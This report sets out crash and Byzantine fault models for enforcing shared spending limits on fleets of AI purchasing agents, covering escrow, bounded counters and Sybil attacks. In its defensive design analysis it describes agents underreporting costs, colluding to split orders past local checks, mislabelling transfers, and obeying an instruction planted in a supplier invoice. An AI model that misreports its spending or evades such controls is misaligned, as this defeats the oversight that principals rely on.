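# Crash-fault and Byzantine threat models for enforcing shared limits on AI agents

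## What do the crash and Byzantine models assume?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose and take actions, such as placing orders, moving money or editing files. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation responsible for it. A principal with many agents may want a rule that covers all of them together, such as a cap on their total daily spending. A condition on the combined actions of all agents is called a global invariant. The enforcer is the system that allows or refuses actions so that the invariant holds.

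An enforcer consists of several programs and machines that exchange messages, and any of them can go wrong. Its designer has to decide beforehand which kinds of fault to allow for. Research on distributed systems mostly uses two models. In the crash model, a participant follows the protocol until it stops, and then does nothing. In the Byzantine model, a participant may do anything, including lying, colluding and sending different messages to different parties. Systems that enforce shared limits usually assume only crashes. That assumption is reasonable for database servers under one owner's control, but more doubtful for agents that read text from strangers and report on their own conduct.

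### Fifty agents and one limit

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each agent manages one product line and may place supplier orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it can order. The company tolerates $250,000 of exposure per trading day across all fifty agents. On an ordinary day, the agents buy independently, and routine demand uses roughly 85% of that amount. Then a price-spike alert reaches every agent at once, and buying immediately makes sense for each of them.

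Exposure is the loss that remains after the company has cancelled or recovered what it can. Mohammadi counts 52% of each order's value as exposure, which is a cautious estimate, but face value is simpler and is enough for studying faults. At face value, five orders of the maximum size use up the day's limit, and one such order from every agent totals $2.5 million. Each of those orders would pass a check on its own size. In the simulation, such size checks alone let exposure reach 2.4 times the limit on average.

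### From crash to Byzantine

A fault model defines the worst behaviour that a design must survive. Gärtner's survey *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments* (1999) makes this precise. Let P be the set of states in which the invariant holds, and let F be a set of faults, each an unwanted step that a participant might take. The system tolerates F if there is a set of states T, containing P, such that neither the program's own steps nor the faults in F ever lead out of T, and the program always returns from T to P once the faults stop. Nothing is guaranteed for states outside T, so a proof that a system survives crashes no longer applies once a participant lies.

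Under a spending cap, the program cannot repair an overspend by returning to P later. A hard limit therefore requires the total to stay at or below $250,000 throughout, whatever faults in F occur. A soft limit, which the fleet may exceed by a known and bounded amount, allows a T somewhat wider than P.

Sedlmeier, Schleger and Helm (2020), in *Atomic Broadcasts and Consensus*, list four classes of fault, each containing the one before. The examples in the table assume that the enforcer uses reservations. It sets budget aside before an order goes out, then confirms the amount if the order happens or releases it if not.

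| Class | What the participant does | What a purchasing agent might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash | Stops, and does nothing more | Its process dies at 10 a.m. and it places no further orders |
| Omission | Leaves out some actions | It places an order and never sends the confirmation |
| Timing | Acts outside the time allowed | It confirms a morning order at 3 p.m., after the reservation has lapsed |
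| Byzantine | Anything at all | It pays $50,000 and reports $5,000 |

The fault classes are nested. A crash is an omission of everything from some moment on, and an omitted message is one that arrives infinitely late. A design that tolerates one class therefore tolerates the smaller classes inside it. Sedlmeier and colleagues note that timing faults exist only where the system guarantees some timing. This is one reason most of the literature deals with crash and Byzantine faults and skips the classes between them.

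In *Atomic Broadcast*, Cristian, Aghili and colleagues (1985) built a family of protocols along this scale, from one that survives only omissions to one that survives any fault. They observed that a protocol becomes more complex and needs more resources with each type of fault it tolerates. In their later version, *Atomic broadcast* (1995), the top of the scale is Byzantine faults that authentication can detect, such as a forged message. Authentication can't detect the false report of $5,000, because the agent really did send it and its signature is valid.

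Definitions of "Byzantine" vary slightly. In *Byzantine Agreement*, a university lecture, Blanton (2026) uses the word only for a process that shows different behaviour to different observers, and treats a value that is wrong in the same way for everyone as a simpler failure. The wider sense, which covers any false message, suits spending limits better because a consistent lie about an invoice does as much damage as an inconsistent one. Telling different parties different things about the same event is called equivocation and needs its own defences.

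### The generals and their assumptions

The name "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which deals with a broken computer component that sends conflicting information to different parts of a system. The paper presents the problem as a story in which divisions of the Byzantine army surround a city, their generals communicate only by messenger, and some of the generals are traitors who "may do anything they wish". Lamport later explained that he wrote the paper mainly to give the problem a name, after seeing how much attention a colourful story had brought to another problem.

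In its basic form, the problem has one commander who sends an order to his lieutenants. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent. The difficulty appears with as few as three generals. If a loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant claims the commander said "retreat", the loyal lieutenant cannot tell which of them is lying.

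The two conditions require agreement, but they don't require the agreed value to be true. If the commander is a traitor, the lieutenants satisfy the first condition by all obeying the same bad order. Similarly, machines in the purchasing fleet can run a Byzantine agreement protocol perfectly and still all record that a $50,000 order cost $5,000.

The Byzantine model does place some limits on what a faulty component can do. For their first solution, Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives as sent, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message. A traitor can lie in his own name, but he cannot alter messages between two others or impersonate either of them. An enforcer for agents needs some equivalent of these assumptions. If one purchasing agent can spend under another's credentials, the second assumption fails, and this form of the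 Byzantine model no longer describes the system.

The most important restriction in every fault model is a bound, usually written f, on how many participants fail. The guarantee holds as long as at most f of the n participants misbehave. Lamport and colleagues show, for instance, that with unsigned messages more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal. The bound applies to a particular kind of participant. Byzantine protocols for replicated services commonly assume a limit on how many of the servers holding the data lie, but no limit on how many of the clients sending requests do. How many agents may be dishonest therefore depends on what the agents do in the system.

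### Safety and liveness

The two kinds of guarantee are safety, which means that nothing forbidden happens, and liveness, which means that permitted work eventually gets done. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the standard formal definitions of both. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions. If an execution σ violates a safety property, then for some i, every execution that begins with the first i states of σ also violates it. For a liveness property, every finite sequence of states can be extended to an execution that satisfies the property, so it is always still possible for the required event to happen.

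"Total spending stays at or below $250,000" is a safety property. If the total is $240,000 and a $20,000 order goes through, that order violates the property, and a refund next week does not undo the violation. "Every order that fits within the limit eventually gets approved" is a liveness property. A design needs both properties, because an enforcer that refuses every order is safe but useless. Mohammadi warns that a budget can keep spending within its limit and still starve routine purchases after a burst, and that an attacker who cannot steal may instead tie up reservations so that nobody else can buy.

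Liveness guarantees only that an order is eventually answered, which may be too late for a purchasing department if a supplier's quotation expires at five o'clock. If the company adds a deadline ("every such order gets an answer within ten minutes"), the requirement becomes a safety property, because a missed deadline happens at a definite time.

### Client, meter, replica, validator

An agent can interact with the enforcer in four roles. A client asks to spend, a meter reports spending, a replica keeps a copy of the balance, and a validator judges other agents' requests. A crash and a lie affect the limit differently in each role.

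A crashed client cannot overspend because it no longer does anything. At worst, it leaves a reservation that nobody confirms or releases, which blocks part of the budget until someone clears it. A lying client can describe a final purchase as refundable to get a lower charge, or split a $200,000 purchase into pieces that each pass the $50,000 check. If the enforcer calculates the charge itself and adds every piece to the shared balance, it will still refuse the client at $250,000, whatever the client reports. If the enforcer accepts the client's own figure, the client is also acting as a meter.

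The danger is greater with a meter. Suppose all fifty agents each place one order at the $50,000 maximum, and the meter reports a tenth of every amount. The company has spent $2.5 million, but the ledger shows exactly $250,000, every entry is well-formed, and the rule appears to hold. A meter that misreports can hide overspending of any size from an enforcer that has no other source of information. It can also overstate spending and shut the other agents out of a budget that is mostly unspent. A meter that crashes only stops reporting, and an enforcer that notices this can protect the limit by counting each reservation as spent in full. The company then loses some purchases it could have afforded.

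Replicas preserve the balance when a machine crashes, though orders must wait if too many crash. A replica that reports false information can break the limit even if every client and meter is honest. Suppose agents have spent $200,000 of a $250,000 limit. The replica reports to two agents that $50,000 remains and hides each agent's purchase from the other. Each spends $50,000, and the total reaches $300,000. Whether one faulty replica can cause this depends on how many replicas an agent must hear from before it acts.

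The effect of a validator crash depends on how the enforcer treats a missing verdict. If it counts as refusal, the crash only delays requests, but if it counts as consent, a crash alone can let requests exceed the limit. Lamport and colleagues faced the same choice and made retreat the default for a lieutenant who receives no order. A lying validator can approve an accomplice's request, block a rival's, or misrepresent itself. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, criticise an earlier voting scheme for language-model agents that weighted each answer by its sender's claimed confidence, because a Byzantine agent can claim full confidence.

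With cautious defaults, a crash in any role harms liveness, while a lie can violate safety, most directly when it comes from one of the three roles other than client. Mohammadi's design makes the same division, treating the agents as untrusted clients and moving pricing and record-keeping out of their control. Its guarantee against overdraft assumes authenticated principals, consistent budget authorities, confirmations that are harmless when repeated, and charges from trusted specifications. Those components form the trusted base, the part that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. A purchasing agent that reads its own invoices and reports the totals is part of that base, even if the designer did not intend it.

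### Behaviour, not motive

The Byzantine model classifies faults by behaviour, not intent, although the word "traitor" suggests malice. When the meter reports $5,000 for a $50,000 order, the agent may have dropped a zero when it read the invoice. The supplier may have hidden an instruction in the invoice that told the agent to report the lower figure. Or the agent may be deliberately concealing the purchase. In all three cases, the enforcer receives the same message and the effect on the limit is the same. Blanton lists similarly mixed causes for ordinary computers: a bad bit in memory, a program bug, a malicious process.

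Lee and colleagues define two kinds of Byzantine language-model agent. A "faulty" agent follows the protocol but gives wrong answers because of internal error, limited capability or uncertainty. An "adversarial" agent deliberately departs from the protocol. The other agents cannot tell the two apart. It may also be that no agent is at fault. *When Messages Go Wrong*, a 2026 study of communication faults among such agents, points out that a message can arrive in readable form with content that is incomplete, out of date or attached to the wrong task. A model that assumes correct delivery has no separate category for this damage, so the designer has to count it as a fault of the sender.

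*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) instead treats language model errors as crash faults because they are incorrect but not adversarial, and so it uses fewer voting agents than a Byzantine design would. This is a mistake by the classical definition, in which a crashed agent returns nothing, rather than a wrong answer that somebody may act on. The vote can still work if a single trusted component collects the answers, because then no agent can tell different voters different things, and a majority of correct answers will win. But that result depends on the trusted collector and on the assumption that only a minority of agents err at once, and depends little on the absence of malice.

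Motive does affect the choice of f. If their errors are unrelated, thirty of the fifty agents will seldom misread invoices in the same hour. But one planted instruction in a price list that all fifty consult could make thirty of them fail in the same hour, and colluding agents can choose when to misbehave together.

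## How do systems hold a shared limit when agents can only crash?

The simplest way to enforce the limit is a single counter that every agent must check before it buys. The counter holds the day's total, and an order goes ahead only if it keeps the total at or below $250,000. Checking the total and raising it must happen in one step. Suppose the total is $240,000 and two agents each want to spend $10,000. If both read the counter before either raises it, both orders go ahead and the total reaches $260,000, even though no agent has crashed or lied.

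Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this race with three concurrent language-model agents under a shared cap of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each agent's call to the model cost 23 units. When the agents checked the budget before the call and recorded the cost afterwards, all three made their calls and together spent 69 units in each of 30 runs. Khan then put a lock around the counter and had each agent reserve an estimated 31 units before calling. Only one agent could then make its call, and no run exceeded the cap. The runs were nearly identical, so they show how the race works but not how often it happens in practice.

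A correct central counter needs a message for every order, can become a bottleneck, and stops every agent from buying while it is down. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, kept one strictly consistent counter in the eastern United States and sent it requests from three data centres. With 100 clients, half of the operations failed because simultaneous updates invalidated each other, and with 200 clients, 90% failed. Fifty purchasing agents that place a few orders a day create far less load, so a central counter is a sensible default for them. The more elaborate methods are useful when agents run at several sites or have to keep buying while the counter is unreachable.

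### Fixed slices

A company can avoid the shared counter by dividing the limit beforehand. Splitting $250,000 equally among fifty agents gives each one $5,000. Each agent can then stay within the limit without exchanging messages, and a crash makes at most the unspent part of one slice unavailable. But if a typical order is $15,000, no agent can place one, although a common pool would cover sixteen. Khan's test had a small version of this problem. Each of three agents had a slice of 20 units but needed to set aside 31, so none could work. When Khan raised the cap to 100 units, the slices grew to 33 and all three agents could work.

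Slices don't have to be equal. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) present a framework that attaches budgets and deadlines to agents' tasks. They also describe slices proportional to each task's expected difficulty and slices that agents request from a coordinator. They suggest holding back 10–15% of the budget as a reserve, which would cut the fleet's equal slices to $4,500 or less. Unequal slices work well if somebody can predict which product lines will need to buy on a given day, but that prediction is likely to be wrong after a price-spike alert.

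### Reserve, confirm, cancel

Escrow keeps the budget in one pool and lets an agent hold part of it while a purchase is under way. O'Neil (1986), in *The Escrow Transactional Method*, designed it for databases where transactions can be long, such as when a clerk enters an order while the customer is still deciding. Locking the whole stock record until the customer decides would block every other sale. Escrow sets aside only the quantity being ordered and leaves the rest available.

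To do this, the database tracks the lowest and highest final values a quantity could have, depending on which open transactions go through. In O'Neil's example, a stock of 100 items has open orders for 50 and 20 and a pending return of 30, so the final stock could be anything from 30 to 130. A new order that must leave some minimum in stock succeeds only if the lowest possible value still meets that minimum.

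For a spending cap, let S be confirmed spending and R the sum of all open reservations. The enforcer accepts a new reservation of c dollars only if

S + R + c ≤ $250,000.

An agent with a $15,000 order first reserves that amount, which raises R by $15,000. If the supplier then charges $14,200, the agent confirms that figure. R falls by $15,000, S rises by $14,200, and the remaining $800 goes back to the pool. If the purchase falls through, the agent cancels the reservation, which lowers R by $15,000 and leaves S unchanged.

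Sixteen open reservations of $15,000 add up to $240,000, so the enforcer refuses a seventeenth even if no agent has spent anything yet and some may still cancel. O'Neil chose immediate refusal because transactions that wait for each other's reservations can block each other forever. A refused program can check whether the highest possible value would have been enough and, if so, try again later.

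The reservation must cover the most that the action could cost. This is easy for a purchase order with a stated price, but harder for a call to a language model, whose cost depends on how much the model writes. Khan's default estimation method reserves four to six times the actual cost. In a trial with live model calls and a $0.05 cap, the system completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18, even though it spent only $0.0404, about four-fifths of the cap.

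### Slices that move

Agents can also hold separate slices of the budget and transfer parts of them to each other. In *The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994), each site has a local limit. Under a spending cap, a site can safely lower its limit at any time, but it may raise its limit only after another site has lowered its own by the same amount.

An agent with a $5,000 slice and a $15,000 order therefore needs the full slices of two other agents. Each of them lowers its own limit to zero before sending a message, and the buyer raises its limit by $5,000 when the message arrives. Between those steps, the limits add up to less than the $250,000 cap. If a message gets lost, $5,000 drops out of use but the cap still holds. After sixteen such orders, the buyers have used 48 of the fifty slices, and the remaining two can't cover another $15,000 order that day.

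A message that arrives twice is more dangerous than one that never arrives. The buyer adds whatever amount the message states, so a duplicate would create $5,000 out of nothing. The bounded counter of Balegas and colleagues avoids this by storing running totals. Each replica keeps a table of how much budget every replica has ever received at the start, passed to each of the others, and used. The amount that replica i may still spend is

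initial grant + total received − total given away − total used.

When two replicas exchange tables, they keep the larger figure for each entry, so a repeated message changes nothing. Only replica i updates the entries for its own gifts and spending, so its record of what has left its slice is always complete. If it has not yet received the update recording a gift from another replica, it underestimates its budget, which can cause an unnecessary refusal but never an overspend.

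To test this, Balegas and colleagues set counters to 6,000 and let clients draw them down from three data centres. The bounded counter allowed no withdrawals beyond the limit, while ordinary counters, which synchronise in the background, allowed an excess that grew with the number of clients. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, a 2018 overview of data structures that replicas can update independently, explains that the basic structures cannot enforce such a limit, but that splitting the budget among replicas makes it possible.

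The design needs some adjustment for agents. A replica that is running low requests half the difference between its budget and that of a replica with more left. The fleet starts the day with equal slices, so this background exchange would move nothing, and the buyer has to request budget when it needs it. Balegas and colleagues also assume that each replica is a data centre with enough internal redundancy never to lose its records. An agent's process could lose them, so it is safer to keep the slices on a few servers than in the agents' own memory.

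Some systems accept a soft limit in return for less communication. *Quota Enforcement for High-Performance Distributed Storage Systems* (Pollack, Long and colleagues, 2007) describes a central service that issues vouchers for disk space, which clients can redeem at any participating server without contacting the central service again. The servers and the central service later compare records to catch clients that have used one voucher twice. Cooperative rate limiting enforces the limit even more loosely. Several gateways count the requests that pass through them, exchange their counts at short intervals and adjust their shares of the limit. Between exchanges, each gateway relies on outdated counts. If five gateways all have $50,000 recorded as remaining and each approves that much, the fleet exceeds its limit by $200,000. Unlike an excess in requests per second, which is over in a moment,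 an excess in binding orders persists after the gateways update their counts.

### A crash before the confirmation

The difficult case for escrow is an agent that reserves budget and then stops responding. An enforcer usually makes reservations expire so that a crashed agent cannot block part of the budget for the rest of the day. In the example below, reservations last thirty minutes and the other agents have already spent $235,000.

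| Time | Event | Confirmed | Reserved | Really spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 | An agent reserves $15,000 | $235,000 | $15,000 | $235,000 |
| 10:01 | The supplier accepts its order, and the agent crashes before confirming | $235,000 | $15,000 | $250,000 |
| 10:30 | The reservation expires | $235,000 | $0 | $250,000 |
| 10:40 | Another agent reserves, buys and confirms | $250,000 | $0 | $265,000 |

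If the agent had crashed before placing the order, the expiry would have been correct, and the fleet would have lost only the use of $15,000 for half an hour.

The enforcer cannot tell these cases apart by waiting. At 10:30 it has received the same messages whether the agent died before ordering, died after ordering, or is still waiting for the supplier's website to respond, so any rule based on those messages must give the same answer in all three cases. A longer timeout makes mistakes less frequent, but it rules them out only if delays have a guaranteed maximum. Balegas and colleagues assume that network delays can be arbitrarily long, and an agent may add its own delays, for instance while waiting for a person to approve the purchase.

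O'Neil avoids the overspend by keeping the money in escrow while the outcome is uncertain. He compares this to a company that sets aside funds for a deal abroad and then loses contact with the site. The company keeps using the rest of its account and takes the reserved money back only when it is clear that the deal cannot have gone through. In two-phase commit, the conventional alternative, all participants prepare and then complete or abandon the transaction together. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina point out that after a failure, participants can be unable to determine the outcome and so keep whole records locked. Escrow has the same uncertainty but freezes only the reserved amount. Even so, ten agents that crash with $15,000 each in escrow would freeze $150,000 of the fleet's budget.

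The enforcer needs evidence from a source other than the silent agent to release the money safely. If every order carries its reservation number, the supplier's or the bank's settlement record can show whether the purchase happened. If the order appears, the enforcer confirms the reservation on the agent's behalf. If it doesn't, the order could still be on its way, so the enforcer also needs assurance that the supplier will refuse any later order with that number. A gateway that places the orders itself makes this easier because it has its own record of what it sent.

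Confirmations must also be safe to repeat. An agent that restarts after a crash may have no record of whether its confirmation arrived, so it should send it again. The enforcer should store the outcome under the reservation number and ignore repeats. Otherwise, a $15,000 order confirmed twice would use up $30,000 of the limit. A confirmation that arrives after the reservation expires must still count, even if it takes the total above $250,000, because rejecting the message would not undo the purchase.

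O'Neil's recovery procedure applies the same idea when the database crashes. On restart, the system replays its log of completed transactions, using time stamps to skip updates that the saved record already includes. By default, it treats every reservation without a completion entry as cancelled. This is safe when nothing happens outside the database before completion, but a purchase order may already have reached the supplier. The fleet would need O'Neil's other option, which is to write each reservation to disk before granting it and keep it through a restart.

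### How current agent systems do it

Ye and Tan recount how two agents got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days, which cost their owners $47,000. Their framework addresses such cases with two layers of control. The cooperative layer states the remaining budget in the agent's prompt, which works only if the agent takes notice. They cite earlier work in which language models often exceeded a stated budget when it was tight. The enforced layer is a monitor outside the agent that adds up consumption after each action and stops the agent once it has exceeded its budget, whatever the agent does.

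The enforced layer works between calls to the model but not during one. The number of tokens (the units of text providers charge for) is known only after a call finishes, so a single large call can exceed the budget before the monitor reacts. This report calls that a soft limit. Ye and Tan tested the framework on fifty research tasks, each shared among three agents, and report no violation of their conservation law, which requires that the agents' slices add up to no more than the total budget. One agent with a slice of 40,000 tokens still used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. The law constrains how the orchestrator divides the budget but cannot by itself keep an agent within its slice.

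Reserving the maximum cost before each call closes most of this gap. Khan compared his reservation library with five common tools on a task that repeatedly retries, under a cap of two cents. All five tools exceeded the cap in every run, while the library never did. Some of the tools limited the number of steps rather than their cost, and others checked the cost only after each call. In a separate test by Khan, Agent Contracts checked the budget before the call and also stayed within the cap. Reservation still fails for models with billed hidden reasoning tokens, because the usual limit on output length does not cover them.

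### Sixty-three overruns

Khan also compiled a catalogue of overruns in real use. He searched the problem reports of 21 open-source agent projects on GitHub for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of the 167 candidates. He counts 63 of the 110 as confirmed incidents. The rest are mostly requests for budget controls or acknowledgements by developers that such controls were missing. The largest loss was roughly $2,150, to a single user.

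Khan sorted all 110 entries, not just the 63 incidents, by cause:

| Cause | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that users could not see properly | 22 |
| Growing context, so that each call costs more | 13 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 |
| No budget control in the software | 12 |
| Several agents drawing on one budget at once | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently dropped | 6 |
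| Images and other media that inflated the cost | 6 |

None of the categories refers to dishonesty or crashes. An agent in a retry loop keeps running and spending money. A cap outside the agent can contain that, because the enforcer can treat the agent like any other client that sends many requests. Incomplete usage data is a harder problem, since it makes the enforcer count the wrong amount even though nobody intended to deceive. Khan cites several reports in which a model provider's usage figures were missing.

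The absence of dishonesty in Khan's entries is weak evidence that agents report honestly. His search terms describe runaway costs, so they would be unlikely to find an agent that concealed its spending, and nobody reports a lie they haven't noticed. He selected most of the projects because they had budget features or known cost problems, and he makes no claim about how common overruns are. His breakdown by cause is also tentative, because a second reader agreed only moderately with his assignments (0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two agreed well on which entries were bugs, feature requests or developers' comments (0.84).

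### Where the enforcer takes an agent's word

These methods can keep a limit when agents crash, but they accept information from agents at four points. One is identity, which determines whose slice or reservation an agent may use. An agent with a colleague's credentials can spend the colleague's $5,000, and a principal that registers ten agents instead of one may collect ten slices.

Another is the amount spent. If an agent reserves $50,000, pays all of it but confirms only $5,000, the enforcer returns $45,000 to the pool for others to spend. Khan's proof that his library respects its cap explicitly assumes that the reported charge is at least the amount billed. He notes that a system doesn't need this assumption if it never refunds the unspent part of a reservation. With reservations at four to six times the actual cost, that would leave most of the budget unused.

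Agents also report when they return budget or pass it on. An agent can place a $15,000 order and then cancel the reservation as if the purchase had fallen through, so the enforcer lends the same money to another agent. If agents can transfer their slices, one that has already spent its $5,000 can still pass that $5,000 to another agent.

The limit still depends on the stored record being accurate. In the bounded counter, each replica records its own budget and spending, and when replicas exchange tables, they keep the larger figure for each entry. If a replica adds $100,000 to its own initial grant, the false figure spreads to every other replica, and no later exchange can lower it.

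## What happens when agents coordinate or split a violation?

Agents can break a shared limit without lying. The purchasing fleet can exceed its daily limit tenfold by placing accurately reported orders that each pass the $50,000 check.

In general, if n agents each spend at most c, all that follows about their total is

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ n × c.

The agents reach that bound if each spends c, so studying the individual checks more closely won't lower it. The checks keep the total within a limit B only if c is at most B/n. For the purchasing fleet, B/n is $5,000, which was too small for a typical order. A cap of c per order is weaker still, because an agent that places k orders can spend k × c.

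Agents can get around a spending limit by splitting a large purchase into smaller ones that are each permitted. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls this a cumulative sum violation and gives the example of three purchases that each comply with the rules but together exceed a daily limit. Detecting it requires a running total for the party the limit applies to. If the limit applies to the company, four orders from four agents must all count towards the same total.

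Agents can all follow their local rules and still break a collective one in areas other than spending. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) gives an example from lending, where every agent treats applicants with equal risk scores equally. If one group's scores run lower, approval rates can still differ by more than a collective rule allows. Other rules concern pairs of runs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves that for one class of these rules, a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never flags a compliant run will detect no violations. A spending limit is easier to check because, once all orders are in one record, it is easy to find the order that takes the total past $250,000, even though that order is no worse than the ones before it.

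Running the local check on more machines does not help. Suppose the company installs it on four replicas and requires three of them to approve each order. All four approve a $50,000 order because it is valid, and they approve fifty such orders even though no machine is faulty. Replication protects a rule from machines that crash or give false answers, but it cannot add a condition that the rule lacks. If the rule instead compares each order with the fleet's total, a single correctly working machine will refuse the sixth $50,000 order. Replication is then useful for protecting that total.

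### A shared ledger for the fleet

Mohammadi's proposed irreversibility budget is a running total of this kind, kept by software that the agents do not control. Each order counts against the ledgers for the agent, the workflow (the group of agents working on the same job) and the company. To reserve a charge, the software checks in a single step that all three ledgers have room for it. If any does not, the software refuses the order. Otherwise, it adds the charge to all three.

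A trusted registry, not the agents, sets the charge for each action. It identifies the action's type from the tool the agent calls and the request the tool sends, and later checks the type against the settlement receipt. If the registry cannot identify an action, it applies the highest charge of any type that fits. An authorized person may approve an order beyond the budget, but the approval goes into a separate, audited account and leaves the ordinary limit unchanged.

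Mohammadi tested the design on the fifty purchasing agents in a simulated day of 1,000 time steps. In a normal step, each agent proposes a purchase with probability 0.0005, or about one purchase every two days. For fifty steps after the price alert, the probability rises to 0.05, which adds an average of 2.5 purchases per agent. The median purchase is about $15,000. The company recovers 75% of a purchase's value on average, so it loses 25%. The ledger charges 52%, and only one purchase in twenty loses more than that.

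Each variant of the simulation ran 300 times with different random numbers. With only the per-order cap and a limit on how often each agent can order, the fleet exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs. With the ledger, it never did, which puts the true rate of overruns below about 1.3% under the simulation's assumptions. Actual exposure with the ledger averaged 0.48 times the limit, leaving about half of the tolerated loss unused, because the ledger fills up with cautious charges of 52% for purchases that lose 25% on average.

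The next test kept the limit at $250,000 and changed the size of the fleet.

| Agents | Exposure with local checks only | Exposure with the shared ledger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Within the limit | About 0.48 times the limit |
| 50 | 2.4 times the limit | About 0.48 times the limit |
| 200 | 9.7 times the limit | About 0.48 times the limit |
| 1,000 | 48 times the limit | About 0.48 times the limit |

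Exposure in the middle column grows almost exactly in proportion to the fleet, by about $12,000 per agent. This is n × c again, with average spending in place of the maximum. The factor of 48 follows from giving a thousand agents the same limit as fifty, so it is weak evidence of how agents behave. A real company would probably raise the limit as its fleet grew, but would still need some way to enforce it.

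Mohammadi also simulated colluding agents that split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass the local checks. The local checks let the whole sum through, and exposure reached 3.9 times the limit. The ledger admitted $459,000, regardless of the size of the pieces. At a charge of 52%, that sum uses about $239,000 of the $250,000 budget. The ledger thus limits the damage without detecting the attack, but the attackers still use nearly all of the fleet's risk budget for that day.

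A circuit breaker, which halts the fleet once observed losses reach the limit, did worse than the ledger because a purchase is already final by the time its loss is visible. Exposure ended at 1.03 times the limit when the breaker detected losses instantly and at 2.2 times when it detected them fifty steps late.

### The cost to ordinary work

When the budget equaled the company's tolerance, the ledger allowed all routine purchases before the price alert but only 14% of the orders in the burst that followed. With half that budget, it still allowed 93% of routine purchases. The budget mostly holds up orders during and after the burst, because once it is used up, routine orders have to wait until the next day. A larger budget allows more of the burst, but overruns return, occurring in up to 33% of runs when the budget was twice the tolerance.

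Other rules recovered much of the lost work. When one workflow misbehaved, the others completed 48% of their work under a single company-wide ledger and 89% when each workflow was capped at 60% of the budget. Letting an authority approve up to fifty extra orders per day brought purchases after the burst back to 93% and added $75,000 to the recorded exposure.

A daily limit of B also allows a total of 3B over three days. In a simulated campaign paced over three budget periods, the ledger reset each period and admitted 72% of the attempted value. Mohammadi added a limit of 1.5 times the tolerance across all three periods, but it either shut purchasing down or made no difference. A company that cares about longer periods needs a separate limit for them, and the simulation does not show how to set one.

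### When the price is wrong

The ledger adds up charges, so its guarantee depends on those charges being accurate. When Mohammadi set them at half their correct level, real exposure exceeded the limit in 32% of runs, but nothing unusual appeared in the ledger. Charges at four times the correct level let only 5% of the proposed value through, which is also a serious mistake, but somebody would notice it within a day.

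Deliberate mislabelling did more damage than a general error. When colluding agents labelled final transfers as "refundable", they moved $1.0 million and the fleet exceeded its limit in 77% of runs. The registry is meant to prevent this by not letting agents choose the label, so correct labelling then depends on whoever writes and audits the registry's entries.

These results have further limitations. Mohammadi measured the ledger's speed on one computer, in memory, without replication, permanent storage or crash recovery. A reservation and its confirmation took 2.6 microseconds, but a ledger that has to survive a machine failure would be slower. The simulation also used constructed prices instead of prices learned from real purchases, which makes the safety results look better than they would in practice. It also leaves out refunds, which makes the effect on ordinary work look worse. The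 study is good evidence that a shared total works when the charges are right, but it doesn't estimate how often they would be.

### One party with many names

Agents that share a budget have an incentive to take more than their share. Mohammadi tried limiting each principal to 5% of the budget, which is $12,500 in charges or about $24,000 in purchases. This cut the value moved by the splitting attack from $459,000 to $200,000, and the fleet stayed within its limit even against forty colluders. The shared total stopped the colluders, since forty individual caps of 5% add up to twice the budget.

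The number of names an attacker uses therefore does not affect the company-wide limit, but it matters a great deal for any rule that depends on the number of participants, such as a cap per principal, an equal share for each agent or a vote among validators. One party can register under several names.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named this problem and showed how hard it is to avoid in a computer network where participants learn about each other only through messages. If no central authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party, a participant has to test newcomers itself or trust the word of those it has already accepted.

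A test for distinct identities can only require something that one party could not do alone, such as solving many computational puzzles at once. Douceur proves that a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ different parties, even if everyone takes the test at the same time. If they don't, the party can present any number of identities, because it can reuse the same resources for each one.

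If a newcomer needs q vouchers, then q dishonest parties can vouch for as many invented identities as they like. Fewer than q can do the same if they have enough resources to pass as q. If the |C| honest participants do not coordinate when they test newcomers, even a single weak party can obtain |C|/q identities, rounded down. For example, with forty honest participants and a requirement of five vouchers, it can obtain eight.

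Letting one party hold several identities weakens every defence that relies on a bound on the number of faulty participants. If a system tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities and each faulty party can hold g of them, it tolerates only a fraction φ/g of faulty parties. A system designed to tolerate one-third of identities being faulty would fail when one in twenty-four parties was faulty, if each faulty party had eight identities.

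Resource tests look especially weak for AI agents. Starting another copy of an agent is easy, and principals differ enormously in how much computing power they can buy, so ρ may be very large. A central authority is the better solution. A single company already has one, because it issues its agents' credentials and can attribute every agent to the right account. Several companies that share a limit have to agree on an authority, and they may already rely on one they didn't choose. Douceur notes that some systems identified computers by their network addresses and so depended on the organisation that assigned the addresses. An enforcer that treats each access key as a separate principal similarly depends on whoever issues the keys.

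### Agents that create agents

One agent can also legitimately become several by delegating part of its task to new agents. Suppose an agent may spend $50,000 a day and has spent $40,000 when it delegates the rest of its work. If the new agent gets its own $50,000 limit, together they can spend $90,000, and each further delegation adds another $50,000.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, prevents this by making a child agent inherit what its parent has already consumed. The child's ceiling may not exceed the parent's, and its consumption starts at the parent's figure or higher, so

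child's ceiling − child's consumption ≤ parent's ceiling − parent's consumption.

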